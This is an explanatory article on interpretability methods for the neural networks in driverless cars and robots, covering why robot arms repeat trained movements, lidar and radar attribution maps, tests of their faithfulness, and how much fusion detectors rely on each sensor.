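# Interpretability of the neural networks that drive vehicles and control robots

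## The models, their sensors, and what it means to explain them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why a trained neural network produced a particular output. In cars and robots, these networks turn readings from lidar, radar and cameras into lists of nearby objects, forecasts of traffic, or commands to motors. Engineers train them on examples instead of writing their rules, so nobody can find the reason a car braked by reading its code. Methods for finding the reason range from mapping which sensor readings mattered to altering a network's internal activity while it runs. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and language models, and how well they work for vehicles and robots is still partly an open question.

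### An arm that reaches for the old place

A common failure that needs explaining is that a robot arm repeats a movement from its training even though the scene has changed. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the arm is given camera images and a written instruction, such as to put the salad dressing in the basket. Many of the models that control the arm are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which add robot motion to a network that already handles images and text, and the good ones complete over 90% of the tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues moved the objects, and even after a small shift the gripper went to where the object had stood in the training demonstrations. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm grasped at the air where it had been, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement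 as before. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang moved the basket five centimetres to the left, and the policy (the network that turns observations into actions) put the soup on the floor.

The behaviour has several possible explanations, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish three of them. Robot training might have destroyed the model's ability to find a named object in an image. The ability might survive but have no effect on the motion. Or it might affect the motion but be outweighed by a stronger influence.

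Their main subject was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. VLAs are transformers, networks that split their input into small pieces called tokens and let each token use information from the others with varying weight. These weights are the model's attention. In scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another, the arm mostly went to the old place, and the gripper closed on the requested object in only 42 of 200 attempts. But the attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position.

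So the ability had probably survived, but a model can encode a location without using it. To test whether this model used the location, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside it. An instruction can affect the action tokens directly, or indirectly through the image tokens. Under a stricter count that left out ambiguous cases, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never did so with the image route blocked, but did so 64 times with the direct route blocked. The intact model had therefore been using the object's true location, but the direct route had usually overridden it by pulling the arm towards the object's location in training. This explanation meets a fairly demanding standard, because it rules out rival explanations and shows what happens when someone intervenes on the model. It is still incomplete, because the arm failed to reach the moved object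 in 136 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked.

### What the sensors deliver

The LIBERO arm uses two cameras, while a driverless car has far more sensors. The sixth-generation system of the robotaxi company Waymo (2024), for example, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 metres.

A lidar sends out laser light and analyses the reflections to produce a point cloud, a list of points in space, each with a position and a reflection strength. Unlike an image, the list has no natural order and holds nothing for the gaps between points. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) has about 508,000 points per frame, recorded at ten frames a second by six lidars on one car. The older nuScenes dataset, recorded with a single lidar, has 34,000. The cloud thins quickly with distance. An object between 200 and 400 metres away consists of 13 to 15 points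 in *AevaScenes*, and in older datasets the count drops to single digits beyond about 150 metres. A method that scores individual points may therefore have only a few points to score in the cases where detection is hardest.

Unlike conventional lidars, the ones on that car also measure how fast each point moves towards or away from the sensor. Feeding this speed to CenterPoint, a standard detector, raised its average precision (a detection score out of 100) from 33 to 67 for moving cars beyond 200 metres. An explanation of such a detector needs to show which points mattered and whether they mattered for their position, their speed or both.

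A radar sensor emits a series of chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily, and compares the echoes with what it sent. *RadarXFormer* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Fourier transform (which splits a signal into its frequencies) over the samples within one chirp gives distance, and a second transform across successive chirps gives speed. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid of distance against speed in which a target appears as a peak. Comparing the signal across antennas adds direction and, in newer "4D" radars, height.

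Most networks never receive this map. A filter first converts the peaks that rise above the noise into points and discards weaker echoes. An explanation that starts from the points cannot recover a pedestrian whose echo the filter discarded. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate that the remaining points number a hundredth to a thousandth of what lidar provides. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three other problems in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*. Signals that bounce off several surfaces produce false returns. Radar measures speed only along the line of sight, so a car that crosses at right angles seems to stand still. A network trained on one radar may also learn that device's processing instead of anything general about radar.

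Cameras produce dense images that capture colour, texture and lettering, which the other sensors do not. They do not measure depth, and glare or darkness degrades their images. These strengths and weaknesses are the usual reason for combining sensors. Waymo (2021) credits lidar with depth and shape and cameras with visual detail, and Waymo (2026) relies on its imaging radar in severe weather.

Sensor fusion needs a common coordinate frame. Engineers can merge raw readings or finished detections, but much current work merges the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each sensor, often in a bird's-eye view, which is a flat grid of the ground around the car. Lidar and radar points have coordinates, so each falls into a cell. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the network commonly estimates how far away the surface behind each pixel is and spreads the pixel's information over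 cells at those distances. In some of the systems that Wu and colleagues review, radar guides this step. The network then combines the information from every sensor in each cell, and a detector works from the combined grid. Sun and colleagues object that the projection often discards height. The combined numbers also don't indicate which sensor they came from, which makes the network's output harder to explain.

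### Four kinds of network

An object detector takes sensor data and returns boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian, a position, a size and a confidence. Explaining a detector usually means explaining one box. A motion forecaster takes the recent tracks of road users, usually with a map, and returns likely future paths. Explaining a forecaster means explaining an estimate of what road users will do, and that estimate may depend on how several of them affect one another.

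A control policy outputs actions. In imitation learning, it learns to reproduce what human demonstrators did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the ones that earned reward more likely. ACT, which Grant and colleagues use for comparison, is a small imitation policy with 80 million parameters that takes no instruction.

VLAs are also control policies, but they are built on a large vision-language model. Some, such as the original OpenVLA, produce motion much as a language model produces words, by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Others use an action expert, a separate part that starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a short sequence of movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that the expert in π0.5 has 300 million parameters,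 against about 3 billion in the vision-language part, and that the two share their attention layers. In Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the expert takes input from the vision-language part through dedicated layers, and by default it receives the words of the instruction only at every fourth layer. The places to look for an instruction's influence therefore differ between the two models.

### Modular pipelines and end-to-end networks

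A developer can chain several networks together or train one to do everything. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, describes a chain in which perception locates the car and the objects around it, prediction estimates how those objects will move, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. People can read what passes between the stages of such a modular pipeline. If the car brakes on an empty road, engineers can check the log to see whether the detector reported a pedestrian, the forecaster predicted that a parked van would move into the lane, or neither. Grant and colleagues point out that engineers can similarly inspect a traditional robot's models of its arm's geometry and control.

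An end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to a path or to motor commands. Its only intermediate results are activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes. In a pipeline, engineers can use the log to find which stage went wrong, but if that stage is itself a neural network, the log doesn't explain why. Some end-to-end driving networks also output bounding boxes and forecasts, but these help explain the chosen path only if the path depends on them.

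### What counts as an explanation

The international standard that ITF cites defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. This definition leaves much open, including whether those factors must be the ones that actually produced the results. Three distinctions make the idea more precise.

An explanation can be post-hoc or built-in. Post-hoc explanations come after training, for a network whose designers didn't plan for them. A built-in explanation is part of the design. For example, a driving network might have to output a few named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and compute its steering from those alone. The ITF report states that better-performing learning algorithms are harder to explain, but it also records a view from its expert roundtable that the trade-off isn't necessary and that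 industry should build explainable models from the outset. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are wary of taking built-in explanations on trust. They note that some researchers had treated attention as an explanation by design, and that later work cast doubt on that idea.

Something inside a network can correlate with an output, or with a fact about the world, without affecting what the network does. Attention in π0.5 tracked the moved object while the arm mostly went elsewhere, and only the cuts showed how much that attention affected the arm's movement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosophy of causation to argue that an explanation must imply what would happen if somebody altered the state it explains, and that researchers should check a sample of those implications on the model itself.

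An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it identifies what caused the output, and it can be plausible without being faithful. A picture that highlights the pedestrian in front of a braking car looks right, but it would look just as right if the network had reacted to the shadow beside her. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The 2026 paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers a test that does not depend on how convincing an explanation looks. It proposes that people who have seen a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's output for a similar input than people who have seen only the model's answer to the original input.

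Faithfulness comes in degrees. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that some input will always expose a gap between the explanation and the model. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, presumably requires a high degree of faithfulness.

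### Five methods in plain terms

*Attribution* scores each part of an input, such as a lidar point, a radar cell or a whole sensor, by how much it contributed to one output. Some methods calculate how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in that part, while others delete the part and run the network again.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a known quantity, such as the speed of the car ahead, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

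A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. Researchers use it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and they hope each feature will represent only one.

*Steering* changes an activation along a chosen direction while the model runs, to see or control the effect on behaviour. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that steering VLAs altered the speed and height of a robot's movements.

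*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another run that differs in some chosen way, for example in the instruction. If the output changes, the copied activations carried something that caused the change. Grant and colleagues have extended the technique to whole attempts at a task to test whether robots replay stored movements.

### Open and closed loop

An open-loop test feeds a network recorded data and compares its output with what the human driver or demonstrator did next. Because the data is recorded, the network's output has no effect on the next frame. In a closed loop, the output moves the car or the robot arm, which changes the next camera image. One complete attempt at a task in a closed loop is called a rollout.

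Small errors can compound when a policy drives a car, but not when it is tested on recorded data. Suppose a policy steers one degree off course at 20 metres per second. In a recording, the next frame is the same whatever the policy does, so the error does not carry over. On a road, the car drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second. After a few seconds, the camera shows the lane from a position that is rare in the training data, where the policy is likely to make larger errors and drift further.

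A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake at each step makes 0.1 mistakes on average over a 100-step task on recorded data. In a closed loop, if one mistake spoils every step after it, the average number of bad steps is about five, and doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples it. This rough estimate is pessimistic, since a policy that has learned to recover will correct some of its drift.

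Explanations face the same problem. Wulff and Cangelosi measured the influence of instructions in a sample of 10,000 recorded steps. This can show where in a network the words matter at a given moment, but only a rollout can show whether a difference at one step changes where the arm ends up. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts and treat them as the ground truth for any claim about mechanism.

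## Attribution: which lidar points and radar returns a detector used

Attribution, the most basic way to explain a detection, scores each sensor reading by how much it contributed to that detection. When engineers lay the scores over a point cloud as a heat map, the result usually looks sensible. Checking whether it is right is harder, partly because the three common ways of computing the scores measure slightly different things.

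### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly. If $F$ is the confidence of one detected box, the gradient score of input $x_i$ is $\partial F/\partial x_i$. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all inputs, so the method takes little compute. It fails when the output has levelled off. If so many points lie on a car that moving any one of them slightly leaves the confidence at 99%, every gradient is close to zero, even though those points are the reason for the detection.

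Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, avoids this by collecting gradients along a path. The path leads in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that should contain no evidence, to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen steps. The scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in the output between the baseline and the actual input. The baseline for images is usually a black image, but point clouds have no equally obvious baseline.

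The occlusion score of a part is the drop in the output when the network runs without it:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Deletion tests work on any detector because they need no access to the network's internals, but they miss redundant evidence. Suppose a detector reports a car whenever it receives points from the roof or from the bumper. Deleting only one of these sets of points leaves the box in place, so both score zero.

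Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The score of a part is its average effect over every order in which the parts could join the input:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ parts, and $F(S)$ is the output when the network receives only the parts in $S$. In the example, the roof and the bumper each get one half, which seems fair. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of subsets doubles with each added part. Three whole sensors have only eight combinations, but nobody can run a detector on every subset of the 34,000 points in a nuScenes frame, so programs have to estimate the values from samples.

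### How OccAM scores lidar points

In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first method for scoring how much individual points contribute to a lidar detection. Using gradients for this is difficult because many detectors start by sorting points into grid cells, and gradients can't pass through that step. OccAM uses occlusion instead, hiding most of the point cloud at random thousands of times and recording how well the detector still finds each object.

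Removing a single point would reveal little, since hundreds of others may lie on the same car. OccAM therefore divides space into cubes with 20-centimetre edges and keeps or discards all the points in a cube together. Before each run, it shifts and rotates the grid at random, so two neighbouring points share a cube in some runs but not in others. This lets the method score each point separately even though it removes whole cubes.

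The chance of keeping a cube depends on its distance from the sensor, because a car at 10 metres fills about four times as many cubes as one at 50 metres. With a single probability for the whole scene, the detector would find the near car in almost every run and the far car in almost none, and neither result would show which points matter. Schinagl and colleagues measured how the density of occupied cubes falls with distance and made the chance of keeping a cube inversely proportional to that density. A cube at 25 metres has a 15% chance of being kept, and the chance is lower for closer cubes and higher for more distant ones.

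After each run, OccAM scores the similarity between the original box and every box the detector finds in the thinned cloud, and keeps the highest score. The score is zero if the classes differ or the boxes do not overlap. Otherwise it is the product of four numbers: the new box's confidence, one minus the distance between the centres in metres, the overlap of the two boxes after alignment, and one minus the difference in heading in radians. For example, a new box with a confidence of 0.8, a shift of 20 centimetres, an aligned overlap of 0.9 and a heading difference of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

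The score of point $j$ is then the average similarity over the runs in which the point survived:

$$\psi_j \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{ij}}$$

$S_i$ is the similarity in run $i$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is 1 if the point was kept in that run and 0 if it was not. A point with no influence gets roughly the overall average instead of zero, so only differences between points are meaningful. With 3,000 runs, one cloud takes about 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fine for studying a failure afterwards but far too slow for use on the road.

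Schinagl and colleagues compared three detectors on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes. PointPillars sorts points into vertical columns, SECOND sorts them into small boxes called voxels, and PV-RCNN uses both voxels and raw points. All three relied heavily on the roofs of cars and hardly at all on the doors. PointPillars also relied on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly. SECOND relied less on the plates and more on the A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen. PointPillars' columns are probably too coarse to resolve these posts. PV-RCNN relied on the A-pillars more than the other two did, and moderately on the plates and lights. For pedestrians, all three relied most on the outline of the head and shoulders.

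When Schinagl and colleagues trained PointPillars without reflection strength, its attribution map shifted from the licence plates towards the edges of the car. We would expect this shift if the plates had mattered because they reflected strongly.

The maps also helped explain mistakes. PointPillars mistook a dumpster for a car, and the high scores lay on the dumpster's upper rear edge, where a car might have a roof rail. It also misjudged a trailer that had a licence plate. Some detections remained even after every point inside the box was removed. The detector also reported objects in boxes that were already empty, and the maps linked these detections to gaps in the returns from the ground. A car blocks the laser and leaves such a gap behind it, so PointPillars had presumably learned to treat these gaps as evidence of an object. This is a problem for any method that scores points, because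 it can mark only the points around a gap.

### Looking inside the detector

OccAM has to run the detector thousands of times because it treats it as a black box. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the detector's activations instead. At an intermediate layer, the detector has a list of numbers for every occupied voxel. FFAM stacks these lists into a matrix $A$ and approximates it as a product $HW$ of two non-negative matrices. The 64 rows of $W$ are recurring patterns, which may correspond to things like wheels or roofs, and $H$ gives the strength of each pattern in each voxel. FFAM adds up each voxel's 64 strengths to make a map of the whole scene, assuming that the voxels that matter for detection are those with many active patterns.

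To get a map for one object, FFAM takes the numbers that describe its box (position, size, confidence and so on) and adds up their absolute values into a single quantity $\ell$. It then computes how sensitive $\ell$ is to each voxel's activations and multiplies this by the scene map:

$$m_v = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_k \Big|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_{vk}}\Big|\Big)\cdot \mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{j} H_{vj}\Big)$$

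A voxel scores highly only if it is rich in patterns and affects this box. Because the layer is coarser than the point cloud, FFAM finally gives each lidar point a weighted average of the scores of up to 16 nearby voxels. Replacing $\ell$ with a single property, such as height, produces a map for that property alone. For cars, the height estimate depended mainly on points at the top, while most other properties depended on the four corners.

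*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) applies integrated gradients to the points themselves. Its method, Saliency-LiDAR, gathers an object's points at one corner of the region around it, rather than fading them out, and moves them back to their true positions in 25 steps, collecting gradients along the way. It keeps only the gradients of the best-matching box, converts the positions to the object's own frame, and adds up the maps from many scenes on a grid seen from above. For cars 5 to 8 metres away, the important areas lay along the edges, and the centre had weak and sometimes negative scores. The maps for PointPillars peaked at the left corner, while those for SECOND formed an L along the edges of the box.

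Three methods give different accounts of how SECOND recognises a car. OccAM highlights the roof and the A-pillars, FFAM the four corners, and Saliency-LiDAR an L shape. Some of the disagreement is easy to explain. A map seen from above cannot separate a roof from whatever lies beneath it, and a lidar a few metres away usually gets returns from two sides of a car, which form an L. The training data also matter. Schinagl and colleagues found that the importance of plates, lights and fenders to SECOND changed after training on Waymo's data. But an engineer who wants to know what the detector uses would still get a different answer from each tool and need some way to choose between them.

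### Using attributions to flag false detections

Nobody can read a heat map for every box that a car's detector produces. Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022), in *XC*, tested whether a program could use attributions to spot false detections. They reasoned that the evidence for a real object should lie mostly inside its box. They scored the cells of the bird's-eye grid that PointPillars builds from the points, because they doubted that integrated gradients would make sense for a list of points whose length and positions vary. For each box that PointPillars produced, they then computed the share of the attribution that fell inside, either by adding up the cells' scores or by counting the cells whose score passed a threshold.

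The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen true detection would rank above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 means guessing. On KITTI, with about 67,000 boxes per model, counting the lidar points in the box achieved 0.720, the best attribution measure 0.908, and the class score that the detector already outputs 0.971. On Waymo's data, the corresponding figures were 0.701, 0.793 and 0.965.

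Attributions therefore contain some information about whether a detection is real, but the detector's own confidence contains more. Combining the two helped mainly when objects had few points. For pedestrians with fewer than 100 points, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well true detections are separated from false ones, from 0.492 to 0.540.

Plain gradients did better in this study than the more elaborate integrated gradients, which did worse than counting points for KITTI pedestrians. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula. With a baseline of zero, this factor gives every empty cell a score of zero. But empty cells are informative, because a pedestrian appears in lidar data as a filled shape and a car as a hollow shell. Dropping the factor raised the average precision-recall figure for pedestrians from 0.149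 to 0.321, though plain gradients reached 0.547. The empty boxes in the OccAM study suggest the same limitation.

Liu and colleagues averaged the attribution maps of SECOND's correct detections and, separately, those of its false ones, and the two averages looked much alike. The detector had apparently found a familiar pattern where there was no such object. The two groups differed more clearly in point density, which was only about a third as high in the false detections. A map may show an engineer what fooled the detector, as with the plate on the trailer, but it is a poor way to tell that a detection is false.

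### Why nobody can check a radar heat map by eye

Attribution scores are harder to interpret on a radar's range-Doppler map than on a lidar heat map, where a person can see that the high-scoring points lie on a licence plate, for example. The axes of a range-Doppler map are distance and speed, so two cars driving side by side at the same speed can fall into the same cell. One car can also fill many cells, because the parts of a rolling wheel move at anything from zero to twice the car's speed. A high score at 20 metres and 3 metres per second could come from a pedestrian's leg, a wheel or an echo off a wall.

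People can misread radar data even when the data look like a picture. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Datcu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) discusses radar images of the ground taken from aircraft and satellites, in which a single bridge can appear as several bright parallel lines. This happens because part of the signal returns directly, while the rest first bounces between the bridge and the water. Someone who mistook the lines for several bridges would also misread any heat map laid over them.

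In *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (2022), Sun, Servadei and colleagues also had to deal with the number of heat maps. Their network counts the people in a room using millimetre-wave radar, the broad type used in cars. Its inputs are the real and imaginary parts of two range-Doppler maps, one of which covers a longer time to resolve speed more finely. Shapley scores produce a heat map for every pairing of these four inputs with a possible count from zero to eight, so one frame yields at least 36 heat maps.

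Sun and colleagues used the scores to improve the network rather than to give people something to read. They recorded up to eight people in an office and trained the network on about 1.5 million frames, reaching 65.8% accuracy. They then retrained it ten times, each time adding about 15,000 new frames in which it had miscounted the people. They gave more weight to the added frames whose heat maps for the wrong and right counts differed more. After the last session, the network was 3 percentage points more accurate than one retrained with equal weights (4 points according to the paper's abstract).

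This gain probably did not come from knowing where the evidence lay. One of the two weighting rules adds up the difference over the entire map. But the Shapley scores for an answer always sum to the network's output for that answer minus a constant. The total therefore depends only on how far the network's output for the wrong count exceeded its output for the right one, and contains no information about individual cells. The other rule uses only cells that supported the wrong count, so it keeps some of that information. When the experiment was repeated on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both rules reached 81.9%, compared with 79.0% for equal weights. Weights from the predicted probabilities also gave 79.0%, so perhaps the scale of the weights mattered more than anything in the maps.

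### Readable inputs and physical checks

When people cannot read a network's input, a developer can replace it with one they can read. *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (Tatarchenko and Rambach, 2023) describes how Bosch did this for a network that classifies objects from their radar reflections. Each reflection has six features: distance, speed, reflection strength and three coordinates. The usual design processes every reflection separately. The Bosch design combines all of an object's reflections into one 20-bin histogram per feature and passes the six histograms to a network with only 2,293 parameters. The dataset had about 189,000 samples from test tracks and real roads, with a tenth reserved for testing. The network averaged 0.90 accuracy over five classes, compared with 0.87 for DeepReflecs, the best earlier method.

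Occlusion suits histogram inputs because values are easy to leave out. In one case, the network classified a manhole cover as something to drive under, like a bridge. When Tatarchenko and Rambach removed only the highest elevation value, the network correctly classified the cover as something to drive over. This makes sense, since one false height reading would make a flat object look like an overhead one. Across the test set, removing 90% of the elevation values hurt performance far more than removing 90% of the sideways positions, and bridges and street lights in particular became harder to recognise.

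Another option is to check the network's answer against physics without examining how the network reached it. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) does this for the moments before a crash, when an error in another car's estimated heading could affect emergency braking or airbags. A network proposes a box for the car from a single radar frame. A physical model then predicts the reflections that a car in that position should produce, given which sides face the radar, how strongly they reflect at that angle and what the wheels add. The program rotates the box in one-degree steps, up to ten degrees either way, and adopts the rotation whose predicted reflections best match the measured ones in position, number and strength.

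On 1,192 test frames, the average heading error fell from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees, and the share of frames with an error of five degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. All the data came from one test vehicle, recorded indoors with a stationary sensor. In an earlier trial, Engert and colleagues gave the physical model headings that were already correct, and it still rotated them by 3.35 degrees on average, about as much as the network's typical error. A small correction is therefore weak evidence that the network was wrong. Checking headings this way could still be useful on the road, since it needs neither human labels nor access to the network, but it doesn't show which reflections the network used.

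### Testing whether the scores are right

Attribution maps are usually tested by removing or adding the points they score highest. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring points first and measures how quickly the detected box diverges from the true one. An insertion test starts without the points and adds the highest-scoring ones first. Each test's score is the area under the curve of overlap with the true box, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. Liu and colleagues ran both tests on SECOND with KITTI data and on CenterPoint with Waymo data. They included two methods from image recognition, Grad-CAM (which explains a class as a whole) and ODAM (which explains single objects).

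| Method | KITTI deletion | KITTI insertion | Waymo deletion | Waymo insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.095 | 0.897 |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.885 | 0.252 | 0.853 |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.863 | 0.562 | 0.871 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.797 | 0.332 | 0.805 |

FFAM came first in every column, but the deletion and insertion tests ranked the other methods differently. On the Waymo data, OccAM was the worst method by deletion and the second best by insertion. Liu and colleagues think its random masks cannot cover Waymo's larger point clouds well enough.

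The matrix factorisation that gives FFAM its name contributes little to these deletion and insertion results. On KITTI, the gradient part alone scored 0.082 on deletion and 0.909 on insertion. The full method did better mainly on measures of whether the map falls on the object. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring point lies inside the true box, the hit rate rose from 93% to 99%. These measures test plausibility more than faithfulness. If a detector infers a car from the gap the car leaves in the ground returns, a faithful map should put its highest scores outside the box, which the pointing game would count as a miss.

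In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, instead of removing parts of the input. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when its weights are randomized. Plain gradients passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, barely changed because they mostly traced edges in the image.

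Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. Uninformative noise passes it easily. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence after the layers above are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. The test can still expose a map that mostly copies the input. Integrated gradients may produce such maps, because its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ imprints the shape of the input on the map. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that its maps looked better than plain gradients but were less useful for sorting true detections from false ones.

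Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion methods. A point cloud with most of its points missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the detector could fail because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing points mattered.

Tatarchenko and Rambach could delete values from DeepReflecs only by replacing them with zeros, because the network needs a value for every feature of every reflection. Doing this to 5% of the sideways positions cut its accuracy from 0.866 to 0.431. The histogram network can leave values out, and its accuracy fell only from 0.900 to 0.899 with 5% of the sideways positions removed, and to 0.881 with 90% removed. Sideways position therefore seems to matter little for the task, and DeepReflecs probably lost accuracy because the zeros were unfamiliar. Someone who ran only the deletion test on DeepReflecs would have concluded that sideways position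 was vital.

Schinagl and colleagues reply that real scenes also lose neighbouring points together, for example when one car hides part of another. This is fair for a single missing block, but less convincing for a cloud that has lost 85% of its cubes at 25 metres, scattered over the whole scene. Their control experiment is a better answer. They removed points from inside the detected boxes, starting with the most important, starting with the least important, or at random. Detections got worse fastest when the most important points went first and slowest when the least important did. All three orders produce unnatural clouds, so unnaturalness alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

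A designer can also make missing data normal for the network, as the histogram classifier does, but for a detector that already exists, the altered inputs must be made more realistic. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, using a simulated radar that tracks up to five targets within 20 kilometres. A reinforcement-learning agent divides each 2.5-second cycle between following known targets and scanning for new ones. To explain its decisions, they used LIME, which runs the network on many slightly altered copies of an input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

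Ordinary LIME alters each input independently, so it could make a target more distant without making it harder to track, which hardly ever happens. Lu and colleagues therefore altered only 11 of the 16 inputs and trained a second network to fill in matching values for the other five, the tracking costs. The linear model's average error in reproducing the agent's decisions fell from 2.27 to 1.95, while the time per explanation rose from 0.42 to 1.70 seconds. The scores indicated that the time the agent gave a target depended mostly on the uncertainty in that target's position in the previous cycle, and less on the uncertainty in the other targets' positions.

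More realistic inputs improved the approximation, but it may still be poor. The agent can assign at most 2.5 seconds to a target, so even an error of 1.95 is large if the errors are in seconds, as the set-up implies. When Lu and colleagues let the linear models make the decisions, the improved version also scored slightly higher than the agent it was supposed to explain, whereas an exact copy would have scored the same.

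## Sensor fusion: which sensor the decision rested on

Whether a car can keep driving with a dirty lidar depends on how much its detector relies on the lidar as a whole, which scores for single lidar points don't measure. A network relies on a sensor to the extent that its output would change if that sensor's data changed and everything else stayed the same.

Reliance on a sensor is easy to confuse with what the sensor's data contain and with what the network could do without the sensor. A cyclist may be plainly visible in the camera image while the network detects her from lidar alone. Here the network does not rely on the image, and it might or might not be able to detect her from the image if the lidar failed.

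### Removal costs, Shapley values and redundancy

Suppose a detector scores 0 with no sensor, 0.90 with the camera alone, 0.90 with lidar alone and 0.95 with both. Removing either sensor lowers the score by only 0.05, which makes both look almost irrelevant. Each sensor's Shapley value is much larger, because it averages the sensor's effect over every order in which the sensors can be added. The camera adds 0.90 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.475. The lidar's is the same, and the two add up to 0.95.

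Removing one sensor shows how much worse the detector gets when that sensor fails and the other keeps working. The Shapley value divides credit for the full score among the sensors. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) uses it to assign each type of sensor a share of the predictive performance.

Shapley values don't show whether sensors are redundant. Another detector that also scores 0.95 with both sensors, but 0 with either one alone, would again have Shapley values of 0.475 each, even though it stops working when one sensor fails. An engineer who claims that camera and lidar can substitute for each other therefore needs the single-sensor scores, which are 0.90 each for the first detector. With only two sensors, each of these scores is the full score minus the drop in score when the other sensor is removed. This calculation no longer works if radar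 is added, because removing the camera leaves both lidar and radar.

Real detectors are far less balanced than the example. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), Essl, Moscati and colleagues compared three camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes. BEVFusion is a standard design that joins the features of both sensors in a bird's-eye grid. UniBEV is designed to cope with missing sensors. SB-BEVFusion is BEVFusion trained on a mix of both sensors, camera only and lidar only. The table gives mean average precision out of 100. The Shapley values are calculated from the other columns, assuming that a detector with no sensors scores zero.

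| Detector | Both | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Shapley, camera | Shapley, lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 | 5.8 | 61.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 | 20.5 | 43.7 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 | 55.9 |

BEVFusion's camera earns nearly all of its 5.8 points by improving on lidar. Alone, it is almost worthless.

### Most fusion detectors lean on one sensor

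BEVFusion is typical of camera-lidar detectors in relying more on lidar than on cameras. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports results for seven such detectors that scored between 67 and 71 on intact nuScenes data. They scored 56 to 62 with every camera off, and none scored above 0.1 with the lidar off.

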